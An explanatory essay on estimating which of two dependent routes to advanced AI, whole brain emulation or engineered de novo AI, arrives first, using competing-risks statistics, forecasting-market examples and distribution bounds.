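# Forecasting which of two dependent routes to advanced AI arrives first

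## The rival routes to advanced AI and the question of order

Several routes could lead to artificial intelligence (AI) that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and forecasters have long tried to estimate the probability that one route does so before another. This is difficult because the routes are dependent. The same causes, such as cheaper computing, can speed up more than one route, and progress on one can change the prospects of the others. Most of the forecasting compares whole brain emulation, which copies a particular human brain into software, with AI that engineers build without copying a brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a 2014 article for The Conversation that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, "but we don't know which of them will get there first".

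### The routes

De novo AI is AI that people build by engineering and training, without copying a brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, says it requires enough computing hardware and enough progress in AI research. Today's large language models belong to this route because they can finish a sentence as a person would without reproducing the architecture of a brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares them to aeroplanes, which use jet engines and a metal frame to fly without feathers.

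Neuromorphic AI uses some of the brain's algorithms or structure without copying a whole brain. It needs hardware too, and enough neuroscience for programmers to identify the principles on which the brain works. They can fill gaps in their knowledge with algorithms of their own.

Whole brain emulation ("emulation" for short) is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan of it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say it requires recording the activity of living brains, mapping the brain's structure, and running a model built on both kinds of data and connected to a body. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that a full database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment would be enough to build one. Its builders might still not know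 how those parts produce intelligence.

"Emulation" is a stronger claim than "simulation" because an emulation reproduces the internal causes of a system's outputs, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

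Some projects would fall between the routes. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The economist Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox faced the same problem when they bet on whether emulation-based AI or some other kind would dominate first. They agreed to decide the bet by whether the actual outcome is closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to the general algorithms that typically appear in AI journals.

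### Dates as probabilities

The arrival time of a route is the date on which it first meets a stated criterion, or infinity if it never does. The waiting time is the number of years from now until arrival. Both are unknown, so a forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. The resulting distribution for one route taken alone is called its marginal distribution. An example appears alongside Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site. In October 2025, a group of 173 forecasters gave a median date of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. The median is the date by which the route has an even chance of having arrived. Because the range spans 165 years, the median alone is not very informative.

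A forecaster can also describe a route by its hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. If de novo AI had a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, its median waiting time would be between 13 and 14 years, and it would have a 36% chance of not arriving within 20 years. A real hazard rate is unlikely to stay constant, since a cut in funding would lower it and a better technique would raise it.

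The joint distribution assigns a probability to every pair of arrival times, so it captures how the two dates are related, which the two marginal distributions leave out. The ordering probability, the probability that a named route arrives before the other, is the total probability of the pairs in which that route is earlier. For emulation, it is $P(T_E < T_D)$, where $T_E$ is the arrival time of emulation and $T_D$ that of de novo AI.

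A made-up case with only two possible dates for each route shows why this matters:

| De novo AI arrives | Emulation arrives | First to arrive | Probability if the dates are independent | Probability if the dates move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2045 | De novo AI | 18% | 28% |
| 2035 | 2065 | De novo AI | 42% | 32% |
| 2055 | 2045 | Emulation | 12% | 2% |
| 2055 | 2065 | De novo AI | 28% | 38% |

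Both columns of probabilities have the same marginal distributions. De novo AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2055, while emulation has a 30% chance of arriving in 2045 and a 70% chance of arriving in 2065. A forecaster asked about each route separately would give the same answers in either case, but the probability that emulation comes first is 12% in one column and 2% in the other.

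The 12% comes from multiplying the 40% chance that de novo AI is late by the 30% chance that emulation is early, which is valid only if the two dates are independent. The 2% applies if a shared cause, such as cheap computing, brings both routes forward. Emulation still has a 30% chance of arriving in 2045, but in nearly all of those cases de novo AI arrived ten years earlier. If the two routes instead competed for the same money, so that progress on one slowed the other, the probability that emulation comes first could rise above 12%.

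In this example, one route always arrives first. If there is a chance that neither route ever arrives, the two ordering probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is that chance.

### Why people want to know the order

Much of the interest comes from people who think safety depends on which route arrives first, but they disagree about which order is better. Eth argues that it would be better to get emulation before de novo AI, and reads Bostrom as leaning the other way because de novo AI would follow emulation anyway and bring a second dangerous transition. Both regard neuromorphic AI as a bad route to take first.

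If the order of arrival matters, funders choosing which route to speed up need to know more than which one is safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the expectation that emulation and AI will arrive close together as one condition that favours promoting emulation. One reason is that a grant that brings emulation forward by five years changes which arrives first only in futures where emulation would otherwise have arrived less than five years after AI. The grant would not change the order in any row of the table above, because the dates in every row are at least ten years apart. Estimating how often the two arrive close together requires their joint distribution, which cannot be worked out from two separate forecasts.

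Some writers doubt that emulation research is worth speeding up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, concludes that investing in emulation before human-level AI is probably not cost-effective, partly because their likely dates hardly overlap. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different worry, that a half-successful emulation programme would mainly speed up other AI.

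### What counts as arriving

None of these probabilities has a definite meaning until somebody states what each route must do to count as having arrived. For emulation there is a long list of candidates. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria, whose lower rungs (a parts list, a complete scan, a database that combines them) are milestones and do not yet amount to emulation. Above them come:

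- a functional brain emulation, which shows basic activity typical of a brain, such as a sleeping or waking state;
- a species-generic emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn;
- an individual emulation, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills;
- a social role-fit emulation, which can, for example, perform all the tasks of a normal human job.

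Two further criteria are that the emulation is conscious and that it is the same person as the original. Both depend on philosophical questions, which Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave aside.

Decades could separate one stage of brain emulation from another. According to the 2026 memo, expert dates for human brain emulation generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. Such a model can keep its synapses fixed, so it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, another Metaculus page for the site's question about order, requires much more than this, since the emulated human must be "functioning, lasting, sane". Anyone who uses the experts' dates to answer the Metaculus question will therefore date emulation too early.

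By a lenient enough criterion, something like emulation has already happened. Schons describes a 2024 run in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed, taking roughly ten hours. It meets Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for the term "whole brain", which is at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. But the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run lacks even the complete scan on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder.

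Metaculus sets a demanding criterion for the rival AI, which must equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities", and its question was still open in October 2025. Someone who accepted neuron count as the test for emulation and the Metaculus wording as the test for other AI would have to conclude that emulation won in 2024. If the test for emulation were instead a lasting, sane emulated person, de novo AI would become the strong favourite, although the technology would be the same. I doubt that anyone would defend the first pair of criteria, but milder mismatches are easy to make because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, brain emulation has no standard evaluation criteria.

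Judging arrival by economic effect can also change the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 but expected US output to grow only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official or private medium-run baseline of 2.0%. If those respondents are right, de novo AI could meet a capability criterion years before it meets an economic one. The gap may be wider still for emulation. The 2026 memo puts the cost of running one emulated brain at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so an emulated person could exist for a long time before employing one became profitable. De novo AI could therefore be the first route to change the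 economy even if emulation is the first to produce a working human-level mind.

Hanson and Fox built an economic criterion of this kind into their bet. The bet is settled when non-biological intelligence of at least human level first controls more computing power than biological humans do. Whoever backed the kind of AI that controls more of that power on that date wins. A single expensive emulation in a laboratory would not win the bet, however early it arrived.

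### When there are three routes

With three routes, the pairwise ordering probabilities are not enough to tell which route is most likely to arrive first. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, engineering leads, and the routes arrive in the order de novo AI, neuromorphic AI, emulation. In the other, neuroscience leads, and the order is reversed. Each route then has a 50% chance of arriving before each of the others, but neuromorphic AI has no chance of arriving first. If all six possible orders were equally likely instead, the pairwise probabilities would be the same, but neuromorphic AI would have a one-in-three chance of arriving first.

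Pairwise comparisons can run in a circle even when the three quantities compared are independent, a result known as the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of $\mathbb{Z}^d$* (2026) constructs an example with three scores that have the same average. Score 1 exceeds score 2 with probability 132/256, score 2 exceeds score 3 with probability 131/256, and score 3 exceeds score 1 with probability 129/256. If a higher score means an earlier arrival, each route is more likely than not to beat one rival and more likely than not to lose to the other, so the pairwise results don't identify a favourite.

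A forecast of whether emulation will arrive before every other route to AI therefore has to compare it with the earliest of those routes. The Metaculus question resolves as Yes only if emulation succeeds before any other form of human-level digital intelligence, and in October 2025 its 434 forecasters gave that a 1% chance.

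## What a forecast arrival date is conditional on

People who answer the question "When will emulation arrive?" have to assume something about AI, and they do not all assume the same thing. The question has at least three sensible readings:

- the actual-world date: when emulation arrives as history really unfolds, including any help from AI that arrived earlier;
- the held-back date: when emulation would arrive if something kept de novo AI from arriving;
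- the yearly hazard: the chance that emulation arrives in a given year if neither route has arrived before then.

Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) puts no condition on AI, so its November 2073 median is a forecast of when emulation will actually happen. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation is decades away if human-level AI does not arrive, but that it could follow within several years if it does. These two estimates are compatible because they depend on different conditions.

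Medical statisticians make much the same distinction. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) discusses a trial in men with prostate cancer, some of whom die of heart disease first. It separates the risk of dying of the cancer if no other cause of death were possible, the risk of dying of it when other causes are possible, and the rate of cancer deaths among men still alive. A drug that caused fatal heart attacks would lower the second risk even if it had no effect on the tumour. Similarly, a surge in AI progress would lower the chance that emulation comes first even if it had no effect on emulation research. The analogy is imperfect because emulation can still arrive after AI, whereas a man who has died of heart disease cannot later die of cancer.

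Confusing the readings can badly distort an estimate of which route comes first. Suppose that de novo AI has a constant hazard of 8% a year. Emulation has a hazard of 0.4% a year until AI arrives and 20% a year afterwards, because AI then does much of the work. Emulation has a 4.8% chance of coming first (calculated below), but its median actual-world date is about 13 years away, compared with nearly nine for AI. Someone who took those 13 years as a measure of emulation's own progress, and compared the two dates as if they were independent, would give emulation a 37% chance of coming first. Most of that 37% comes from the faster progress that emulation makes only after AI has arrived.

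How much this matters depends on how much AI would speed up emulation. On Metaculus, 76 forecasters gave a 1% chance on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most tasks. That is about 0.2% for each of the five years after AGI arrives. The confusion would do little harm if AI speeds up emulation so slightly, but a great deal if the memo is right that emulation could follow within several years.

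### Learning that AI is late and making it late

The held-back reading is also ambiguous. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is a small play-money market on whether somebody will emulate a human brain before 2053, when no other human-level AI exists yet. Its price was 38%.

The condition that advanced AI has not arrived could describe something a forecaster learns. Someone who finds in 2053 that there is still no advanced AI has reason to think that chips stopped getting cheaper, that a war or a slump cut research budgets, or that intelligence is harder to produce than it looked. Most of these would have slowed emulation too. Or the condition could describe the result of government action, such as an enforced ban on advanced AI in 2027. A ban would not be evidence that progress was going to be slow, though it might separately affect emulation by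 freeing researchers to work on it or depriving them of useful tools.

A made-up case with two possible worlds shows the size of the difference:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability today | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of advanced AI by 2053 | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of emulation by 2053 if there is no advanced AI | 30% | 2% |

If a forecaster learns that AI has not arrived by 2053, the probability of the fast world falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the chance of emulation by that date is 5.5%. If a ban keeps AI from arriving, both worlds stay equally likely, and the chance of emulation by 2053 is 16%. The forecaster starts with the same beliefs in both cases.

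Conditional prediction markets are meant to estimate the first of these numbers. Traders get their money back if the condition fails, so they care only about the futures in which it holds, whatever made it hold. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raises this as an objection to futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by the prices of conditional markets. Dynomight argues that a 90% chance of A if we observe B implies nothing about the chance of A if we bring B about. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives an example in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both whether Hillary Clinton wins an election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. The market then links the two events even though neither causes the other.

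In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem, since a coin toss shares no cause with anything else. That works for small decisions, but a government is unlikely to decide at random whether to ban AI. A forecaster who wants to know the effect of a ban therefore has to ask about it explicitly, and may never be able to check the answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes a forecast that is correct for every condition that can occur from one that is also correct for conditions that cannot. If a worldwide ban has no chance of happening, no outcome will show whether the forecast for it was right.

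The ordinary conditional forecast is good enough for many purposes. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) accept that medical prediction models often don't need a causal interpretation, but argue that models used for decisions often do. An investor who wants to know which route will come first can condition on whatever happens, but someone deciding whether to support a ban needs a forecast of what would happen if the ban were imposed.

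The Manifold question was hard to answer even as a plain conditional. In a comment, Eth first put the chance that emulation would come first, and by 2053, at about 1%. The market's creator, Harlan Stewart, pointed out that it was conditional, so Eth divided the 1% by a 40% chance of no AGI by 2053 and got 2.5%. But Stewart had also said that an emulation tomorrow would settle the market as Yes immediately, even if other AI followed before 2053. Under that rule, the condition excludes only futures in which other AI comes first, so the divisor should be slightly more than 40%. With Eth's numbers, this lowers the answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the correction would be larger for anyone who gave emulation a serious chance.

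The gap between 2.5% and the market's 38% is harder to explain. Multiplied by Eth's 40%, the market's figure implies roughly a 15% chance that emulation comes first by 2053, compared with Eth's own figure of 1%. Some traders may have been thinking of a ban. The market is also so small that the price may just reflect a few careless bets.

### The race as competing risks

Statisticians study races like this one as competing risks, where several events are possible but only the first matters or is observed. Their basic tool is the cause-specific hazard, the yearly hazard from the list above. Let $h_E(t)$ and $h_D(t)$ be the hazards of emulation and de novo AI at time $t$, given that neither has arrived by then, and let $S(t)$ be the probability that neither has arrived by time $t$.

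Emulation wins during a short interval of length $dt$ if neither route has arrived by the start of it, which has probability $S(t)$, and emulation then arrives within it, which has probability $h_E(t)\,dt$. Emulation can win in only one interval, so these probabilities add up:

$$P(T_E<T_D)=\int_0^\infty S(t)\,h_E(t)\,dt .$$

$S(t)$ shrinks at a rate equal to the two hazards together, which gives

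$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t \left[h_E(u)+h_D(u)\right]du\right).$$

The derivation ignores exact ties. With constant hazards of 8% a year for AI and 0.4% for emulation, $S(t)=e^{-0.084t}$ and the integral is $0.004/0.084$, so emulation has about a 4.8% chance of arriving first. Only the ratio of the hazards matters here. Doubling both would make the first arrival earlier but would not change that chance.

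Stopping the integral at a chosen date gives the probability that emulation has come first by then, which statisticians call its cumulative incidence. This probability depends on both hazards, so if the hazard of AI doubled to 16%, the chance that emulation ever comes first would fall to 2.4%, even though emulation had not slowed down. *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* describes the cumulative incidence and the cause-specific hazard as the basic quantities that data can identify when risks compete. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (Mohtashami-Borzadaran, Amini and colleagues, 2020) explains that reliability engineers use the same integral to find the probability that the stress on a system stays below its strength.

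Real hazards will change over time. Emulation must pass through several stages before a human brain is possible, so its hazard should start near zero and rise. Eth's comment fits this pattern, giving emulation about a 3% chance of ever coming first but only about a 1% chance of doing so before 2053. Given a 60% chance of AGI by 2053, emulation would come first in fewer than one in fifty of the cases where either route arrives by then, but in about one in twenty of the remaining cases, assuming some route eventually arrives. So emulation is more likely to come first if AI takes a long time.

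Forecasts in this form need no separate assumption about dependence, because the condition already accounts for it. In the two-world case above, a forecaster who reaches 2053 with neither route in existence should have cut the probability of fast progress from 50% to about 9%, and should give the fast world that weight when estimating the hazard of emulation for that year. The estimate is then much lower than it would be at even odds. Anything that links the two routes, such as cheap chips or a shared slump, affects the estimate through what the forecaster infers from the absence of both.

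This also makes the hazards hard to elicit. A respondent has to imagine being in 2053 after 26 years without success, work out what must have gone wrong, and only then estimate the chance for the coming year. Picturing the laboratories of 2053 as they seem likely from today is much easier, but it answers a different question. An interviewer also needs these estimates for both routes over many years, and small errors matter. If the hazard of emulation is 0.8% instead of 0.4%, emulation's chance of coming first rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, and few people can tell those two hazards apart by intuition.

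Forecasts can also change the hazards, since a widely believed prediction that AI will arrive soon may bring funding or regulation. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that turns out wrong because it leads governments to impose social distancing. Making separate forecasts with and without distancing solves this problem, provided that the forecast affects cases only through distancing and that nothing else influences both distancing and cases. The equivalent here would be a separate hazard for each level of funding, but this would work less well because progress attracts funding as well as resulting from it.

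### What repeated races could not reveal

The race between emulation and AI will happen once. If somebody could watch it on thousands of similar planets and record which route came first on each and when, they would learn how often emulation wins, but not how the two held-back dates depend on each other.

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves this for causes of death. An animal has a potential survival time for each cause, the age at which it would die if that were the only risk. An experimenter sees only the earliest of these times and its cause. A model in which the potential times are independent can always reproduce such data exactly. It can be built by measuring each cause's hazard in the data and giving that cause an independent potential time with the same hazard. These hazards fully determine how often each cause kills at each age,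 so the model produces the same distribution of causes and ages of death as the data. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the potential times are independent.

One of Tsiatis's numerical examples shows what can go wrong. The probability that the first cause would strike after $t_1$ and the second after $t_2$ is

$$\exp(-0.1\,t_1-0.2\,t_2-0.02\,t_1t_2).$$

If the first cause acted alone, an animal would escape it for ten years with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. But among animals that have so far escaped both causes, the hazard from the first is $0.1+0.02t$, which rises with time. An analyst who assumes independence treats this as the hazard of the first cause acting alone, and gets $e^{-2}$, or 14%. If the first cause is emulation and the second is AI, the analyst gets the order right but is badly wrong about when emulation would arrive without AI.

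On the imaginary planets, an observer could wait for emulation to arrive even after AI had arrived first. Young and colleagues call cases where one event leaves the other still possible "semi-competing". But the later date would be an actual-world date, which already includes the effect of AI's help. Differences between planets would be more useful. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds, using measured characteristics of each case that affect the arrival times in one of two standard ways. Forecasters have only one planet, so they cannot use this approach.

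The record does put limits on the held-back date, which Peterson worked out in 1976 and Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, restate. Writing $T_E^*$ for the held-back date of emulation,

$$P(T_E\le t,\ T_E<T_D)\ \le\ P(T_E^*\le t)\ \le\ P(\min(T_E,T_D)\le t).$$

The lower limit counts only the planets on which emulation came first by time $t$. The upper limit also counts every planet on which AI came first by then, because emulation might have been about to arrive on all of them. With annual hazards of 8% for AI and 0.4% for emulation, the chance of emulation within 20 years if something held AI back could be anywhere from 3.9% to 81%. If the two arrival times were independent, it would be 7.7%.

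If the hazard of emulation in a world without AI is also constant, Bedford and Meilijson's results place it between 0.4% and just under 8.4% a year, which means a median wait of between about eight and 173 years. The 173-year figure comes from assuming that the arrival times of emulation and AI are independent. That assumption makes emulation without AI look as slow to arrive as the data allow, just as it makes a part look as reliable as the data allow in the machines Bedford and Meilijson study.

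### The chance that a route never arrives

Many forecasts leave out the possibility that emulation never arrives. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios and found a 50% chance of emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives". It never arrived in 20% of the scenarios because computers stopped improving too soon, so the chance of emulation before 2064 across all scenarios was 40%.

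With Sandberg's other data set on computing, the median date among successful scenarios moves earlier, to 2059, but 51% of scenarios now fail. The chance of emulation by 2059 is therefore about 25%, and it never reaches 50%. Comparing only the medians would make the second data set seem more favourable. Both results also depend on the assumptions that brains are computable and that a scan captures what matters. Sandberg considers the probability of failure on those points impossible to estimate.

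The dates in Schons's essay, the 2030s for a mouse brain and the late 2040s for a human one, depend on a different condition. They assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. Quoting the late 2040s without that condition ignores the chance that the first step fails. Another small market, Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, does offer "Never" as an answer, priced at 11%. "Never" is defined there as physical impossibility, but it also wins if nobody has succeeded by 2100, so someone who expects emulation in 2130 would have to bet on it.

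Even with a good record of progress, it's hard to estimate the chance that a route never arrives. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, discuss the same problem in medicine, where researchers treat some patients as cured, with an infinite time to relapse. They simulated patients who all eventually have the event, but whose hazard rises and falls in waves and comes close to zero between them. Standard tests gave apparently good evidence that some patients would never have the event, with the estimate at more than half when follow-up ended in the first lull and about a quarter when it ended in the second. A long quiet spell in brain emulation could be misread in the same way.

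In the competing-risks formula, it is possible that neither route ever arrives if the hazards fall quickly enough. If the hazards start at 8% a year for AI and 0.4% for emulation, and both halve every ten years, perhaps because funders lose interest, then there is a 30% chance that neither route ever arrives, a 67% chance that AI comes first and a 3.3% chance that emulation does. Given that one of them arrives, emulation's chance of being first is still 4.8%. Both 3.3% and 4.8% are correct, so a forecaster should make clear which one they mean.

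The Metaculus forecast of a 1% chance that emulation comes first is conditional on at least one route succeeding before January 1, 2060, because the question resolves as Ambiguous if neither does. Until an edit in October 2018, that outcome would have counted as a No. The 1% therefore leaves out futures in which both routes take longer, and Eth thought most of emulation's chance of coming first was in those futures.

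## What two separate forecasts settle about the order

Forecasters usually give a separate date distribution for each route, and rarely give the hazards that the competing-risks formula needs. Two separate forecasts narrow the range of possible values for the probability that one route arrives first, but they don't determine a single value. An invented example shows how much they narrow it. Counting from December 2026, route A has a median waiting time of 8 years and route B has one of 40 years, so their median dates are in 2034 and 2066. Both waiting times are lognormal, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a normal distribution, and the standard deviations of those logarithms are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. A therefore has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 3.6 and 18 years, and B has about the same chance of taking between 20 and 81 years.

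Route A could stand for de novo AI and route B for emulation, but the numbers are only illustrative. Each forecast is for the date its route actually arrives, so the forecast for B already accounts for any help from A.

### If the two dates are independent

Let $f_B(t)$ be the probability density of B's arrival at time $t$, and let $F_A(t)$ be A's cumulative curve, the probability that A has arrived by then. If the two dates are independent,

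$$P(T_B<T_A)=\int_0^\infty f_B(t)\,\left[1-F_A(t)\right]dt .$$

The first factor, multiplied by a short interval $dt$, is the chance that B arrives in that interval. The second is the chance that A has not arrived yet. Independence lets the forecaster multiply them, because the chance that A has not arrived is then the same whether or not B has just arrived. The integral adds up these products over every date on which B could arrive first.

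For the example, the sum breaks down like this:

| When B arrives | Chance that B arrives then | Average chance that A has not arrived | Chance that B arrives then and is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 2.4% | 52% | 1.2% |
| 10 to 20 years | 13.7% | 21% | 2.9% |
| 20 to 40 years | 33.9% | 6% | 2.0% |
| After 40 years | 50.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The last column adds up to 6.5% before rounding. The same chance can be calculated directly because the waiting times are lognormal. The difference between their logarithms is normal, so B's chance of being first is $\Phi\left(\ln(8/40)/\sqrt{0.8^2+0.7^2}\right)=\Phi(-1.51)$, or 6.5%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

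*Shiha Distribution* (Shiha, 2026) works out this integral for a new family of lifetime distributions. When the hazards are constant, the integral reduces to B's share of the total hazard, which is how we got the earlier figure of 4.8%.

### Why the medians are not enough

Nearly two thirds of B's 6.5% chance of arriving first comes from futures in which it arrives within 20 years, although it has only a 16% chance of arriving that soon. The result depends heavily on the early tail of B's forecast, which the median does not describe. With the same medians of 8 and 40 years, B's chance of being first would be less than 0.01% if both logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.3, and 22% if both had a standard deviation of 1.5.

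The route with the earlier median can even be the less likely one to arrive first. Suppose A takes 10 years with probability 60% and 50 years with probability 40%, while B takes 5 years with probability 40% and 20 years with probability 60%. A has the earlier median, 10 years against 20. But B arrives first whenever it takes 5 years, and also when it takes 20 years and A takes 50, so B has a 64% chance of arriving first if the two times are independent.

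Statisticians know this problem from the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. The test concerns the chance that a random member of one group scores below a random member of the other, with ties counting half, but many researchers use it to compare the groups' medians. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives several counterexamples to this use, some from real data.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

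Without the assumption of independence, the two forecasts still rule out some answers. Choose any date $t$ and consider the event that A has arrived by $t$ and B has not. Whenever this happens, A is first, so

$$P(T_A<T_B)\ \ge\ P(T_A\le t,\ T_B>t)$$

$$=\ F_A(t)-P(T_A\le t,\ T_B\le t)\ \ge\ F_A(t)-F_B(t).$$

The last step holds because both routes cannot have arrived by $t$ more often than B alone has. The inequality is true for every date, so the forecaster can pick the one that makes A's lead on the cumulative curves largest. Exchanging the two routes gives the matching limit for B, and together they say that

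$$\max_t\left[F_B(t)-F_A(t)\right]\ \le\ P(T_B<T_A)\ \le\ 1-\max_t\left[F_A(t)-F_B(t)\right].$$

In the example, A's lead is largest after 18 years, at the end of 2044, when A has an 84.5% chance of having arrived and B has a 12.7% chance. A therefore has at least a 71.8% chance of coming first, and B has at most a 28.2% chance.

The lower limit is effectively zero. Because B's spread is narrower, its curve eventually overtakes A's, but only after about three million years and by a tiny amount. The full range for B is therefore 0 to 28%, and the 6.5% obtained by assuming independence is in the lower part.

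A's lead is largest where the two densities are equal, because it grows as long as A is more likely than B to arrive in the next moment. For normal curves with unequal spreads, this condition is a quadratic equation, which *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (Schneider, 2018) solves. The same solution works for lognormal waiting times once the forecaster takes logarithms.

The two forecasts alone cannot lower the 28% upper limit on B's chance of arriving first, because a joint distribution consistent with both reaches it. In that distribution, the 28.2% of futures in which A takes longest, more than 12.7 years, are paired with the earliest 28.2% of B's dates, all within 26.7 years. The pairing is in order, with the shortest of these A waits matched to the shortest B wait, and so on up. B then arrives first in all of these futures, and A arrives first in the rest.

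Reversing the match, so that B's earliest dates are paired with A's latest, would give B only a 14% chance of arriving first. That pairing wastes B's earliest dates on futures in which A is so late that a much later B would also arrive first. Perfectly opposed dates are therefore not the worst case for A.

The same reasoning limits the chance that one route leads by a given number of years. If A has arrived by $t+5$ and B has not arrived by $t$, B cannot be first by five years or more. In the example, B's chance of such a lead is therefore at most 21%. The limits still hold if a route may never arrive, in which case its cumulative curve levels off below 100%. B's chance of being first also cannot exceed its chance of ever arriving.

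These limits come from a question Andrei Kolmogorov asked about the sum of two random quantities when only their marginal distributions are known. G. D. Makarov published an answer in 1981, and Ludger Rüschendorf found one independently in 1982. Williamson and Downs extended the result to differences, products and ratios in 1990. The extension to differences applies to the order of two routes, because B is first exactly when $T_B-T_A$ is negative. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) shows how to estimate the limits from data on medical or social treatments.

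*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) corrects a mistake in the literature by showing that Williamson and Downs's lower limit for a difference is not always the best possible when a distribution has jumps. This matters to anyone who forecasts in whole years, because a distribution has jumps if all the probability for a year sits on one date.

If both routes are certain to arrive in 2040, their cumulative curves are identical, and the formula above allows B any chance from 0 to 100% of arriving in an earlier year than A, although the true chance is zero. The remedy is to subtract B's probability of arriving before year $t$ from A's probability of arriving by the end of year $t$. At $t=2040$ the difference is 100%, so B has no chance of arriving in an earlier year than A.

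### The same problem in medicine

A doctor may want to know what share of patients a drug helps. A randomised trial gives the drug to one group and a placebo to another, so it shows the distribution of outcomes with the drug and the distribution without it. But no patient is in both groups, so nobody can use such data to estimate the share who benefit, however large the trial (Ruiz and Madrid Padilla, 2022, *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*). The data only set Makarov's limits on that share.

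*On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which higher scores are worse. Untreated patients score 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, and treated patients score 1, 3 or 5. If the treatment lowers everybody's score by one point, it harms nobody. If it turns a 2 into a 3, a 4 into a 5 and a 6 into a 1, it harms two thirds of patients. If a patient's score with treatment is independent of the score without it, the treatment harms one third. A trial would produce the same data in all three cases. The lowest and highest shares of patients harmed that are consistent with those data are zero and two thirds.

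The one-third figure is also the chance that a random treated patient does worse than a different, untreated patient. Greenland and colleagues were responding to a 2016 article that called this chance "the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment". In the article's example, a weight-loss drug left the treated group one pound lighter on average, and the chance was 48.6%. But if the drug took one pound off every patient, it made nobody heavier. A forecaster who multiplies two separate forecasts makes the same mistake if the dates are dependent, because this compares A's date in one future with B's date in another.

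In 1992 the statistician David Hand showed that the mistake can reverse the conclusion, so that the treatment that looks better when random patients are compared is worse for most individuals. Greenland and colleagues, drawing on a 2018 article by Fay and others, report that this can happen with two normal distributions of equal spread whenever their means are less than 1.35 standard deviations apart. Within that range, the chance that a random patient on one treatment does better than a random patient on the other is between 17% and 83%.

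The same applies to arrival dates. If two lognormal forecasts both have a log-standard deviation of 0.8, the later median must be at least about 2.9 times the earlier one for the forecasts alone to show which route is more likely to arrive first. If the independence formula gives the slower route a 25% chance of arriving first, dependence between the routes could still raise that chance above 50%.

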